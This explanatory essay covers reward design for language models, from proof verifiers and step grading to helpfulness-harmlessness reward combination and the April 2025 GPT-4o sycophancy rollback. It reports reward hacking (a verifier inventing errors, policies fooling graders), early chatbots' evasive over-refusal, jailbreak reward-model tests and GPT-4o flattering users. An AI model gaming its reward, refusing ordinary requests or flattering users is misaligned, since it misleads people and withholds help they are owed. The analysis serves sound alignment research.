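Research has since moved from word problems to olympiad proofs, which often have no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still frequently write invalid proofs and often accept invalid proofs as correct. To address this, the team trained a language model as a verifier. It reads a proof, lists the problems it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for a fatally flawed one.

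At first the verifier's reward depended on how close its score came to a human expert's. That recreated the original problem one level up. The verifier could earn full reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while inventing the errors that justified the score. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to check whether the reported errors were real, and multiplied its rating into the reward:

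$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

This is a graded conjunction, since an accurate score gets no reward if the reasons behind it are worthless. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. However, the second grader also measured that quality, so the improvement partly reflects how well the verifier learned to satisfy that grader.

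The model that writes the proofs must also grade them. If the format is right, its reward is $0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$, where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof and $R_Z$ rates the honesty and accuracy of the self-assessment. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model fully admits the faults and 0 if it claims the proof is perfect. But even a perfect self-assessment can't make up for a worse proof. A half-right proof with a perfect self-assessment earns 0.62, while a complete proof with a useless self-assessment earns 0.76.

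Human experts graded the final proofs for the main competitions. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. These results also relied on a large search, with 64 starting proofs per problem, 64 analyses of each and up to 16 rounds of revision. They show that a trained verifier can guide a model to valid proofs, but they don't show how much of the success came from the reward.

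### How often correct answers hide bad reasoning

Estimates of how often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning vary widely with the model and with what counts as an error. *FAPO* (2025) found this in 20–40% of correct answers from various language models. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) analysed human annotations of such solutions and found that most of the errors were logical fallacies and guesses.

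For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had former olympiad contestants and others of similar standing check solutions that had reached the right answer. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar final-answer accuracy. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini's score fell by only 8%, while o3's fell by almost 30%, to 59.5%. A ranking by final answers would have hidden nearly all of that difference.

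A more recent physics study, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), found a milder problem. It examined 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to very hard questions. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 contained an error, but the error undermined the argument in only two. The other errors were slips that the model repaired or abandoned, mistaken side remarks, and miscalculations too small to matter. In one of the two serious cases, the model had to say whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down, and it answered "down", reasoning that the *amplitude* decreases. The study did not count a missing justification as an error, so its standard is more lenient than a proof grader's.

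How much these solutions harm training is also debatable. According to *FAPO*, they help early on, when reaching the right answer is progress for a weak model, even through flawed reasoning. They become less common as training continues but never disappear, and because they earn the same reward as sound solutions, they keep reinforcing unreliable reasoning. A grader that punished every bad step from the start might therefore slow early learning.

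### Whether step-by-step grading is worth the cost

The obvious objection to process supervision is the amount of human work it requires. Uesato and colleagues needed one to four tokens of labels per question for final answers and hundreds for full solutions. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of automated proof grading, 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours on evaluation. Even experts disagree about where an argument fails. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first one.

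Automation has weakened this objection. Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5 could judge proofs for about 40 cents each with 89.3% accuracy, compared with an estimated 90.4% for human judges. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to help label 152,005 steps without human annotators. In an audit, Claude Opus 5 disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled "correct", although an audit by another language model is weaker evidence than one by mathematicians.

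The more serious worry is that a policy will learn to fool the grader. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a language model wrongly accepted 168 of 500 answers, while a rule-based checker wrongly accepted none but rejected 52 correct ones. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) cites evidence that such errors are systematic and that systematic false acceptances can make training stall or collapse. Both papers are about checking final answers, so they bear only indirectly on step graders, but a grader that accepts a malformed answer may well accept a malformed argument too. Self-grading is a further weakness, since three of the four models that Dekoninck and colleagues tested graded their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs.

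It is much harder to get a flawed proof past Lean, but a person or program must first translate the ordinary proof into Lean's formal language. *LeanSide* (2026), a system that does this, rarely passed a flawed proof, but it reported an error in 11 of 56 fully correct ones. A policy trained on such verdicts would sometimes lose reward for correct proofs.

A grader meant to check each step can also end up checking only the final answer, without anyone noticing. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight language models to find errors in the physics solutions, with and without the correct answer. Having the answer raised their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions they caught and the share of sound ones they passed) from 0.637 to 0.796. All of the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong final answers. On the 24 solutions with a faulty step but the right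 final answer, the models did no better and possibly a little worse. A rule that only compared final answers would have scored 0.888 while catching none of these 24.

The researchers then told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was correct. The share of these solutions the models flagged fell by 66 percentage points, although the working was unchanged. The same mistake could happen by accident in training, since 16 of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely had a defective reference answer. They recommend testing graders without the answer and reporting results separately for flawed solutions that reach the correct answer, which are the equivalent of CoinRun levels with the coin moved.

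Even accurate step scores have to be combined into one reward, so a combining rule still has to be chosen. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), human annotators marked more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps as correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. Averaging the step scores would give substantial credit to the other 68. Requiring every step to be correct suits a proof better, because one invalid step can break it, but this rule would also have rejected the 22 physics solutions whose errors did not harm the argument.

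## One preference label for helpfulness and harmlessness

Nobody can check advice about a difficult colleague the way a grader checks a proof for invalid steps, so chatbot developers often show people two responses and ask which is better. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and its score serves as the reward for training the chatbot. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

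Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 method for paired comparisons. It gives each response a score $r$ and takes the probability that a person prefers response A to response B to be

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the model to minimize $-\log \sigma(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))$, averaged over the recorded choices. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every response to a prompt would change none of the predictions.

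Suppose a user asks how to get past the lock on a phone they found. Response A explains how, and response B declines. A rater thinking about helpfulness picks A, and one thinking about harm picks B. If 75% of the labels favour A, the best-fitting reward for A is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ higher than for B. The same split, and so the same gap, could arise if every rater had applied one standard and found the choice fairly close. The data contain the prompt, the two responses and the winner, but not the rater's reason. Because raters give the aggregate directly, there is no reward profile to go back to. The same is true of the user ratings that OpenAI added to the reward for GPT-4o in 2025.

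### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one task, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* response. The first batch had about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The team then trained a single reward model on the mixture.

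The two sets of labels conflicted so sharply that a reward model trained on only one did much worse than chance at predicting the choices in the other. A model trained on both did reasonably well on each, but early chatbots trained on its scores were often evasive. They gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

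Bai and colleagues attribute this to helpfulness requiring much more skill than harmlessness. A model can probably get a very good harmlessness score just by recognizing harmful requests and giving a response like "I can't answer that." During training, the harmlessness score rose to the top of the range found in the human comparisons, while the helpfulness score stayed well within its range. Mathematics models that learn to be neat before they learn to be correct follow the same pattern.

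The labels also contained little information about good refusals. Because the crowdworkers chose the more harmful response at every turn, their conversations got steadily worse and rarely included a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. The researchers had hoped the model would act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and trying to talk the person out of it. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training partly solved the problem.

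*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same company, changed the labels instead. It reports that the earlier assistant could get stuck giving evasive answers for the rest of a conversation, ultimately because crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. The researchers replaced the human harmlessness labels with the judgements of a language model that compared responses against written principles. They still combined these judgements with human helpfulness labels to train one reward model. The resulting assistant was less harmful at a given level of helpfulness and explained its refusals. However, evaluators were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, so the evaluation standard had changed along with the training.

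### What a single score does with conflicting labels

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. The condition that the rater had in mind is one example, and the rater's income or mood could be another. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of contexts in which response $a$ beats response $b$, with ties counting as half. The *Borda count* of $a$ is its average share of wins over the set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible responses:

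$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b).$$

Apart from scaling, the Borda count $BC(a)$ is the score $a$ would get in an election where each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. The paper's main theorem is that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, so $r(a) > r(b)$ exactly when $BC(a) > BC(b)$. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model flexible enough to give any response any score.

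The proof can be quite short. At the minimum of the training loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. Rearranging gives, for every response $a$,

$$\varepsilon\, r(a) + \sum_{c \in \mathcal{A}} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = |\mathcal{A}| \cdot BC(a),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small penalty that keeps scores from growing without limit. The left side is an increasing function of $r(a)$, and it is the same function for every response. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

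Borda counts ignore how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses. Response $a$ is worth 10 in 60% of contexts and nothing in the rest, $b$ is worth 3 in 90% and 1 in the rest, and $c$ is always worth 2. On average, $a$ is worth 6, $b$ is worth 2.8 and $c$ is worth 2. A majority of labels also favours $a$ over each of the others. Yet the reward model ranks $b$ first, because $b$ beats $c$ in 90% of contexts, which gives $b$ a Borda count of 0.60 against 0.57 for $a$. Without $c$, $a$ would have come first. The ranking of two responses can thus depend on which other responses the developers collected.

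This isn't always a fault, because averaging the values would let a few people with extreme preferences decide the result, which Siththaranjan and colleagues note could be dangerous. They also prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. But because the Borda count is a voting rule, raters may gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

### Three responses with the same score

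Suppose a model can answer a borderline request with full compliance, partial help or refusal. Half of the labels come from raters who judge helpfulness and rank the responses in that order, from best to worst, and half come from raters who judge harmlessness and rank them in reverse. In the table, a response gets one point for each response ranked below it.

| Response | Points for helpfulness | Points for harmlessness | Borda count | Mean points | Variance |
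|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial help | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Each response wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score. This aliasing hides very different distributions of points. Partial help is every rater's second choice, while each of the other two is the first choice of half the raters and the last choice of the rest.

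*Distributional preference learning* (DPL) tries to recover this difference by predicting a distribution of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ and models the choice as

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. A developer can then reward the low end of the distribution instead of the mean. In the table, this would favour partial help, because its worst score is 1 and the others' worst is 0.

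However, DPL couldn't learn the table from these comparisons alone. If the three means are equal, the formula predicts 50% for every pair, whatever the standard deviations are. The data would also look the same if half of the raters ranked partial help first and refusal last and the other half did the reverse, which would make full compliance the compromise. The model has to infer the standard deviations from comparisons with other responses or from similar prompts. The compromise also isn't necessarily right, because the designer may want a refusal for a truly dangerous request, however much the raters disagree.

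### The jailbreak experiment

A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get a chatbot to do something its training discourages. Many jailbreaks work by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's comparisons and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to test whether mixed labels contribute to chatbots' vulnerability to these prompts.

With the original labels, mixing the two conditions caused fewer problems than the researchers wanted for their test. Most prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to elicit bad behaviour, so the reward model could use the prompt to predict which condition applied. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite condition. When GPT-3.5 and the human rater labelled for the same condition, their labels matched 63% of the time, about as often as those of Anthropic's researchers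 and crowdworkers had.

The test used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, each with one safe and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate is the share of these pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary comparisons in which it scored the human-preferred response higher. The risk-averse versions scored responses by the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution.

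| Reward model | Labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Mixing the labels produced a model that preferred the harmful response in a quarter of the pairs. DPL by itself made this slightly worse, and only the risk-averse rule improved it. At best, the number of such pairs fell from 47 to 25, while helpfulness accuracy dropped by two points. A model trained only on harmlessness labels did much better on the jailbreaks but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

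DPL was also useful for diagnosis. The researchers calculated the share of variation in predicted scores that came from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response's distribution. For the mean-and-variance version, this share was 0.89 with helpfulness labels, 0.77 with harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both. A developer who saw such a drop after merging two datasets would have reason to suspect that the datasets measured different things.

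The experiment scored existing responses and did not train a chatbot on the rewards. The relabelling also made the conflict harder to detect than it was in Anthropic's data, so 25.1% isn't an estimate for a real assistant. The risk-averse rule penalizes disagreement as a proxy for harm, so it could also lower the score of a useful answer that raters dispute for other reasons. Its main advantage is that it works when nobody recorded which condition each rater applied. If that information exists, the developer can train separate models.

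### A separate cost model with a limit

*Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model on helpfulness comparisons and a *cost model* on harmfulness comparisons. The cost model also learns from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out, the loss for a pair in which $y_1$ is more harmful than $y_2$ is

$$-\log\sigma\big(c(y_1) - c(y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1 c(y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2 c(y_2)\big),$$

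where $s$ is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the cost of unsafe responses above zero and that of safe ones below it. Without them, only differences in cost would mean anything, and a fixed limit on cost would make no sense.

The chatbot then has to be as helpful as possible while its average cost stays at or below a limit $d$. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the quantity that training uses as

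$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - d)\,\big].$$

At any moment this is a weighted sum with $\lambda$ as the weight on harm, but $\lambda$ rises during training while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The designer chooses how much harm to allow, and the algorithm finds the weight. This improves on tuning the weights by trial and error, as the driving researchers did. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that the method lowered the cost scores of a small chatbot, Alpaca-7B, and raised its reward scores. Those scores came from learned reward and cost models, so they are weaker evidence than human ratings.

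The limit applies to the average, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones. Suppose $d = 0$, and a chatbot gives 90 answers with a cost of −1 and 10 with a cost of 5. The average is −0.4, which satisfies the constraint even though a tenth of the answers are clearly unsafe. The chatbot could also lower its average by making harmless answers more cautious.

Recent work has focused more on this constraint than on whether to separate the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and proposes a version that meets it with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method keeps rewards and costs separate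 but trades them off while the chatbot generates an answer, without changing its weights. Any guarantee about measured cost still depends on the accuracy of the cost model.

### Llama 2's switch

Meta's Llama 2, a family of language models released in 2023, also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Instead of adding the scores, Meta switched between them. If $H$ is the helpfulness score and $S$ the safety score, each between 0 and 1, the combined score is

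$$R = \begin{cases} S & \text{if the prompt is tagged as a safety prompt or } S < 0.15, \\ H & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The rule resembles gating, because helpfulness counts only if a response passes a safety threshold. A very helpful response with a safety score of 0.05 gets 0.05. On prompts tagged for safety, though, helpfulness never counts, so the formula doesn't penalize a refusal for being unhelpful.

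The switch also puts two different measurements on one scale. On an ordinary prompt, a response with $S = 0.14$ fails the safety threshold and scores 0.14 however helpful it is, while a response with $S = 0.16$ and $H = 0.05$ passes but scores lower, at 0.05. A gate would rank every passing response above every failing one, for example by adding 1 to the score of each response that passes.

### A sum that behaves like "and"

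Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the sum but transform each score first. They start from a goal: the trained chatbot should produce the responses that the original one would give, restricted to those that are good. Let $G = 1$ mean that a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is good, and let $\pi_0$ be the original policy. By Bayes' rule, the target is

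$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\; P(G = 1 \mid x, y)^{1/\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ controls how strongly training favours good responses. (Plain conditioning corresponds to $\gamma = 1$.)

RLHF usually maximizes a reward $u$ minus $\gamma$ times a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy under this objective is known to be

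$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{u(x,y)/\gamma}.$$

The two expressions match if $u = \log P(G = 1 \mid x, y)$. Wang and colleagues call a response good if a rater would prefer it to a reference response. The Bradley-Terry formula gives this probability as $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$, so the reward should be $u = \log\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$.

With several conditions, the goal is for a response to be good on all of them. If the judgements are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

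$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Suppose one response has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 0.9 chance on harmlessness. Another has a 0.99 chance on helpfulness but only 0.45 on harmlessness. Summing the Bradley-Terry scores gives a tie, because each response's odds multiply to 81. With the transformed scores, the chances of being both helpful and harmless are 0.81 and about 0.45. At $\gamma = 1$, training favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

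The transform also limits the reward for improving a response that is already very good. If a response's chance of beating the reference rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the raw score would make the policy about ten times as likely to produce it, while the transformed score would make it 1% more likely. A reward model probably can't distinguish such responses reliably, so the large raw bonus mostly trains the policy to exploit the reward model's errors.

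This rule is softer than the strict conjunctions in some medical checklists, because a high chance of meeting one condition can still partly make up for a low chance of meeting the other. The lopsided response, with a 0.45 chance of being good on both conditions, still scores higher than one with a 0.6 chance on each, since $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. A designer who wants to exclude any response that will probably fail on harmlessness also needs to set a threshold for harmlessness.

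The derivation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that responses given a 90% chance of winning win about 90% of the time. Bai and colleagues found good calibration for a model trained only on helpfulness and slight underconfidence for one trained on both sets of labels, but their models became less reliable at high scores, which training pushes responses towards. The second assumption is that the judgements are independent for a given prompt and response. If a response has a 0.5 chance of being good on each of two conditions, the formula gives 0.25 for both together. The true figure could be anywhere from 0, if the raters who approve of one always reject the other, to 0.5, if the same raters approve of both, and separate reward models can't show where in that range it falls.

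The choice of reference response also affects the balance between the conditions, much as weights do in an ordinary sum. A lower reference for harmlessness makes that condition easier to satisfy, so training focuses more on helpfulness. For the main training runs on both conditions, Wang and colleagues raised the helpfulness reference to the estimated 75th percentile of the original model's responses, after finding that the plain sum worked best with slightly more weight on helpfulness.

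In their experiments, a response counted as a win if it beat the original model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum produced more wins than the best weighted sum of raw scores, which usually lost ground on one of the two conditions. It also did better when the researchers picked the best of up to 191 sampled responses. That setting leaves little room for reward hacking, so the gain probably came from the "and" effect. In separate tests on single conditions, the transform reduced two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, which Anthropic's early chatbots also tended to do. Language models judged the responses. The main comparison was with a weighted sum, so the results don't show whether the transform would beat Safe RLHF's constraint or Llama 2's switch.

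### When separate models bring no gain

The weighted sum that lost in those experiments already used separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Separating the scores did not help much while the combining rule still let a high score on one make up for a low score on the other.

A single model can also be good enough when the prompt shows which condition matters. Bai and colleagues suggest that their reward models may first identify the type of request and then score the response accordingly. Larger models did this better. When the researchers gave the harmlessness labels ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the largest, with 52 billion. Adding labels for the quality of summaries did not reduce the large models' accuracy on either task, presumably because a good summary rarely conflicts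 with being helpful or harmless. Separate models are most useful for borderline requests, where both conditions apply to the same response and conflict.

Even a separate label may combine several conditions. Anthropic's helpfulness raters had to choose the more helpful *and honest* response, but the researchers did not expect them to check many facts, and the raters often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. In one test, the reward model scored two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. It gave a much higher score to a confident explanation with subtle errors, including the wrong number of electors, than to an answer that admitted to not knowing. A separate harmlessness model would not have caught this, because the missing condition was honesty.

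## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike Anthropic's raters, people who use a chatbot have no instructions about what to judge, so a click on the thumbs-up button can mean that an answer was correct, that it was kind or that it agreed with them. In April 2025, OpenAI added these clicks to the reward for GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, as part of an update. The update made the model so *sycophantic*, or inclined to flatter users and agree with them, that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

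The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

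According to OpenAI, the model not only complimented users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when a user jokingly proposed opening a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential.

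### What the update added to the reward

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once. According to its May post, it tries to consider whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The post says the signals' relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour, which suggests something close to a weighted sum, but it doesn't give the weights or the formula.

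The April update combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It's unclear how new this signal was, because OpenAI's first post about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes such ratings as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models.

Ratings are useful because they come from people with real questions, and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. It combines several conditions in one click, as preference labels do, and users often give it before they know how the advice turned out. Someone who gets an enthusiastic response to a business plan can rate the response at once but may need months to find out whether the plan was any good. OpenAI gave a similar diagnosis in its first post,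 writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### How harmless changes can add up

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that the combination may have made the model sycophantic. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It hasn't said what that signal measures, so the numbers below are invented.

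Take two answers that are identical except that one includes flattery. Suppose the flattery lowers the score on the primary signal by 1 and raises the score on user ratings by 2. If ratings carry a share $w$ of the weight and the primary signal carries the rest, flattery changes the total reward by

$$-(1-w) + 2w = 3w - 1.$$

The flattering answer loses by 0.1 at $w = 0.3$ and wins by 0.05 at $w = 0.35$. Once ratings carry more than a third of the weight, the answer's higher rating outweighs its loss on the primary signal, and training starts to encourage the flattery it used to discourage.

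Even a tiny lead can have a large effect. Because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, a lead of 0.05 pushes the policy just as hard as a lead of 5 if flattery is the only difference between the answers. (OpenAI hasn't said which algorithm it used.)

A similar calculation shows how several changes could pass separate tests. Suppose that flattery initially lowers an answer's overall score by 1 point. Ratings then reduce that penalty by 0.6, and memory and fresher data reduce it by 0.3 each. Any one of these changes alone would still leave flattery with a penalty, but all three together would raise the score of a flattering answer by 0.2.

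| Changes included | Net reward for flattery |
|---|---|
| None | −1.0 |
| User ratings | −0.4 |
| Memory | −0.7 |
| Fresher data | −0.7 |
| All three | +0.2 |

Flattery loses with any one or two of the changes. Their effects add up, but the model's behaviour changes only when the total becomes positive. A tester who looked for flattery in each separate version might find none, while one who measured the margin would see it shrink by more than half when ratings were added. In the real update, memory and fresher data may have affected the model in ways other than through the reward, so the table shows only how small effects in the same direction can accumulate.

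### The review before launch

OpenAI often tests minor adjustments separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates that model before launch. The combined update therefore went through several more tests that it could have failed.

The *offline evaluations* run a model on fixed datasets that test its mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those for behaviour. None of the evaluations used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discourages it and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

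The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused mostly on harm by malicious users. They also covered high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. Excessive praise for a bad business plan doesn't fit either category.

OpenAI also ran *A/B tests*, in which a small number of users try a new model and the company compares the results with those for the existing one. It looked at thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and usage. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had created many candidate versions and tested a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores this way. The version that did best was known internally as HH. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

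The A/B test was a poor check on a model trained to earn thumbs-ups, because it also measured thumbs-ups. A model that had learned to flatter people for better ratings should be expected to do well on it. By choosing the candidate that users liked most, OpenAI may even have selected for more flattery. The primary signal had counted against flattery to some extent during training, but none of the A/B metrics did.

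Hands-on testing, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", was the only stage that picked up the problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" at this stage and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. However, in the New York Times investigation, three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but that is a guess.

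OpenAI launched the update because users in A/B tests liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". In effect, it let good test results outweigh the testers' doubts. The company has promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. If it does, the launch decision will work more like a gate than a weighted sum. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the process and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

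### How much of the problem came from ratings

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI traced the problem in HH to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. In its own post, OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The company hasn't published an *ablation*, an experiment that retrains a model with one change removed to measure that change's effect. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight versions of the model, each scored for sycophancy. Without results of this kind, outsiders can't tell how sycophantic the update would have been if OpenAI had left out the new signal.

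There is some evidence that the new signal wasn't the only cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the late March version, which OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The company kept the March version because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Ratings may have contributed to that version's sycophancy as well, if OpenAI was already using them in some form. Other developers' models have also had the problem. Anthropic tested its own and OpenAI's models in 2025 and was somewhat concerned about potential harms involving misuse and sycophancy with every model except OpenAI's o3.

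*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) looked for a preference for agreement in three public datasets of human preferences. Itefines sycophancy as *inappropriate* agreement, since agreeing with a user who is right is fine. A language model graded how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim was valid, and its grades matched human judgements on about 92% of examples.

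The dataset most like ChatGPT's ratings comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' responses. The preferred response was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The rest were ties. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset collected from annotators in five countries to study diverse values, the gap was 1.5 points overall and −2.3 points for invalid claims, so annotators slightly preferred less agreement with those claims.

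These results make it hard to argue that human feedback always teaches flattery. They also show that a modest average preference for agreement can hide a much stronger one in cases where agreement does the most harm. But the two responses in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may have won for other reasons. The data also doesn't come from OpenAI.

The same study makes it more plausible that memory contributed. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation with a different invented user also raised it, while long generic analytical text lowered it slightly. But the profiles were synthetic, and the experiment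 can't show what memory did to GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Sycophancy scores since the rollback

OpenAI made sycophancy a separate part of the reward for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores in training. On an offline test where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version scored 0.040. In early tests with real users, the fast version's responses were sycophantic 69% less often for free users and 75% less often for paying ones. These figures compare GPT-5 with the GPT-4o then in use, so they don't show how sycophantic the withdrawn update was.

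Once a sycophancy score becomes part of the reward, it is no longer a held-out criterion. If OpenAI used a similar grader for training and testing, some of the improvement may come from GPT-5 learning what that grader detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises the related worry that this kind of training will eventually make sycophancy harder to spot instead of removing it. It still describes the change as a large short-term improvement, because the earlier flattery was so blatant.

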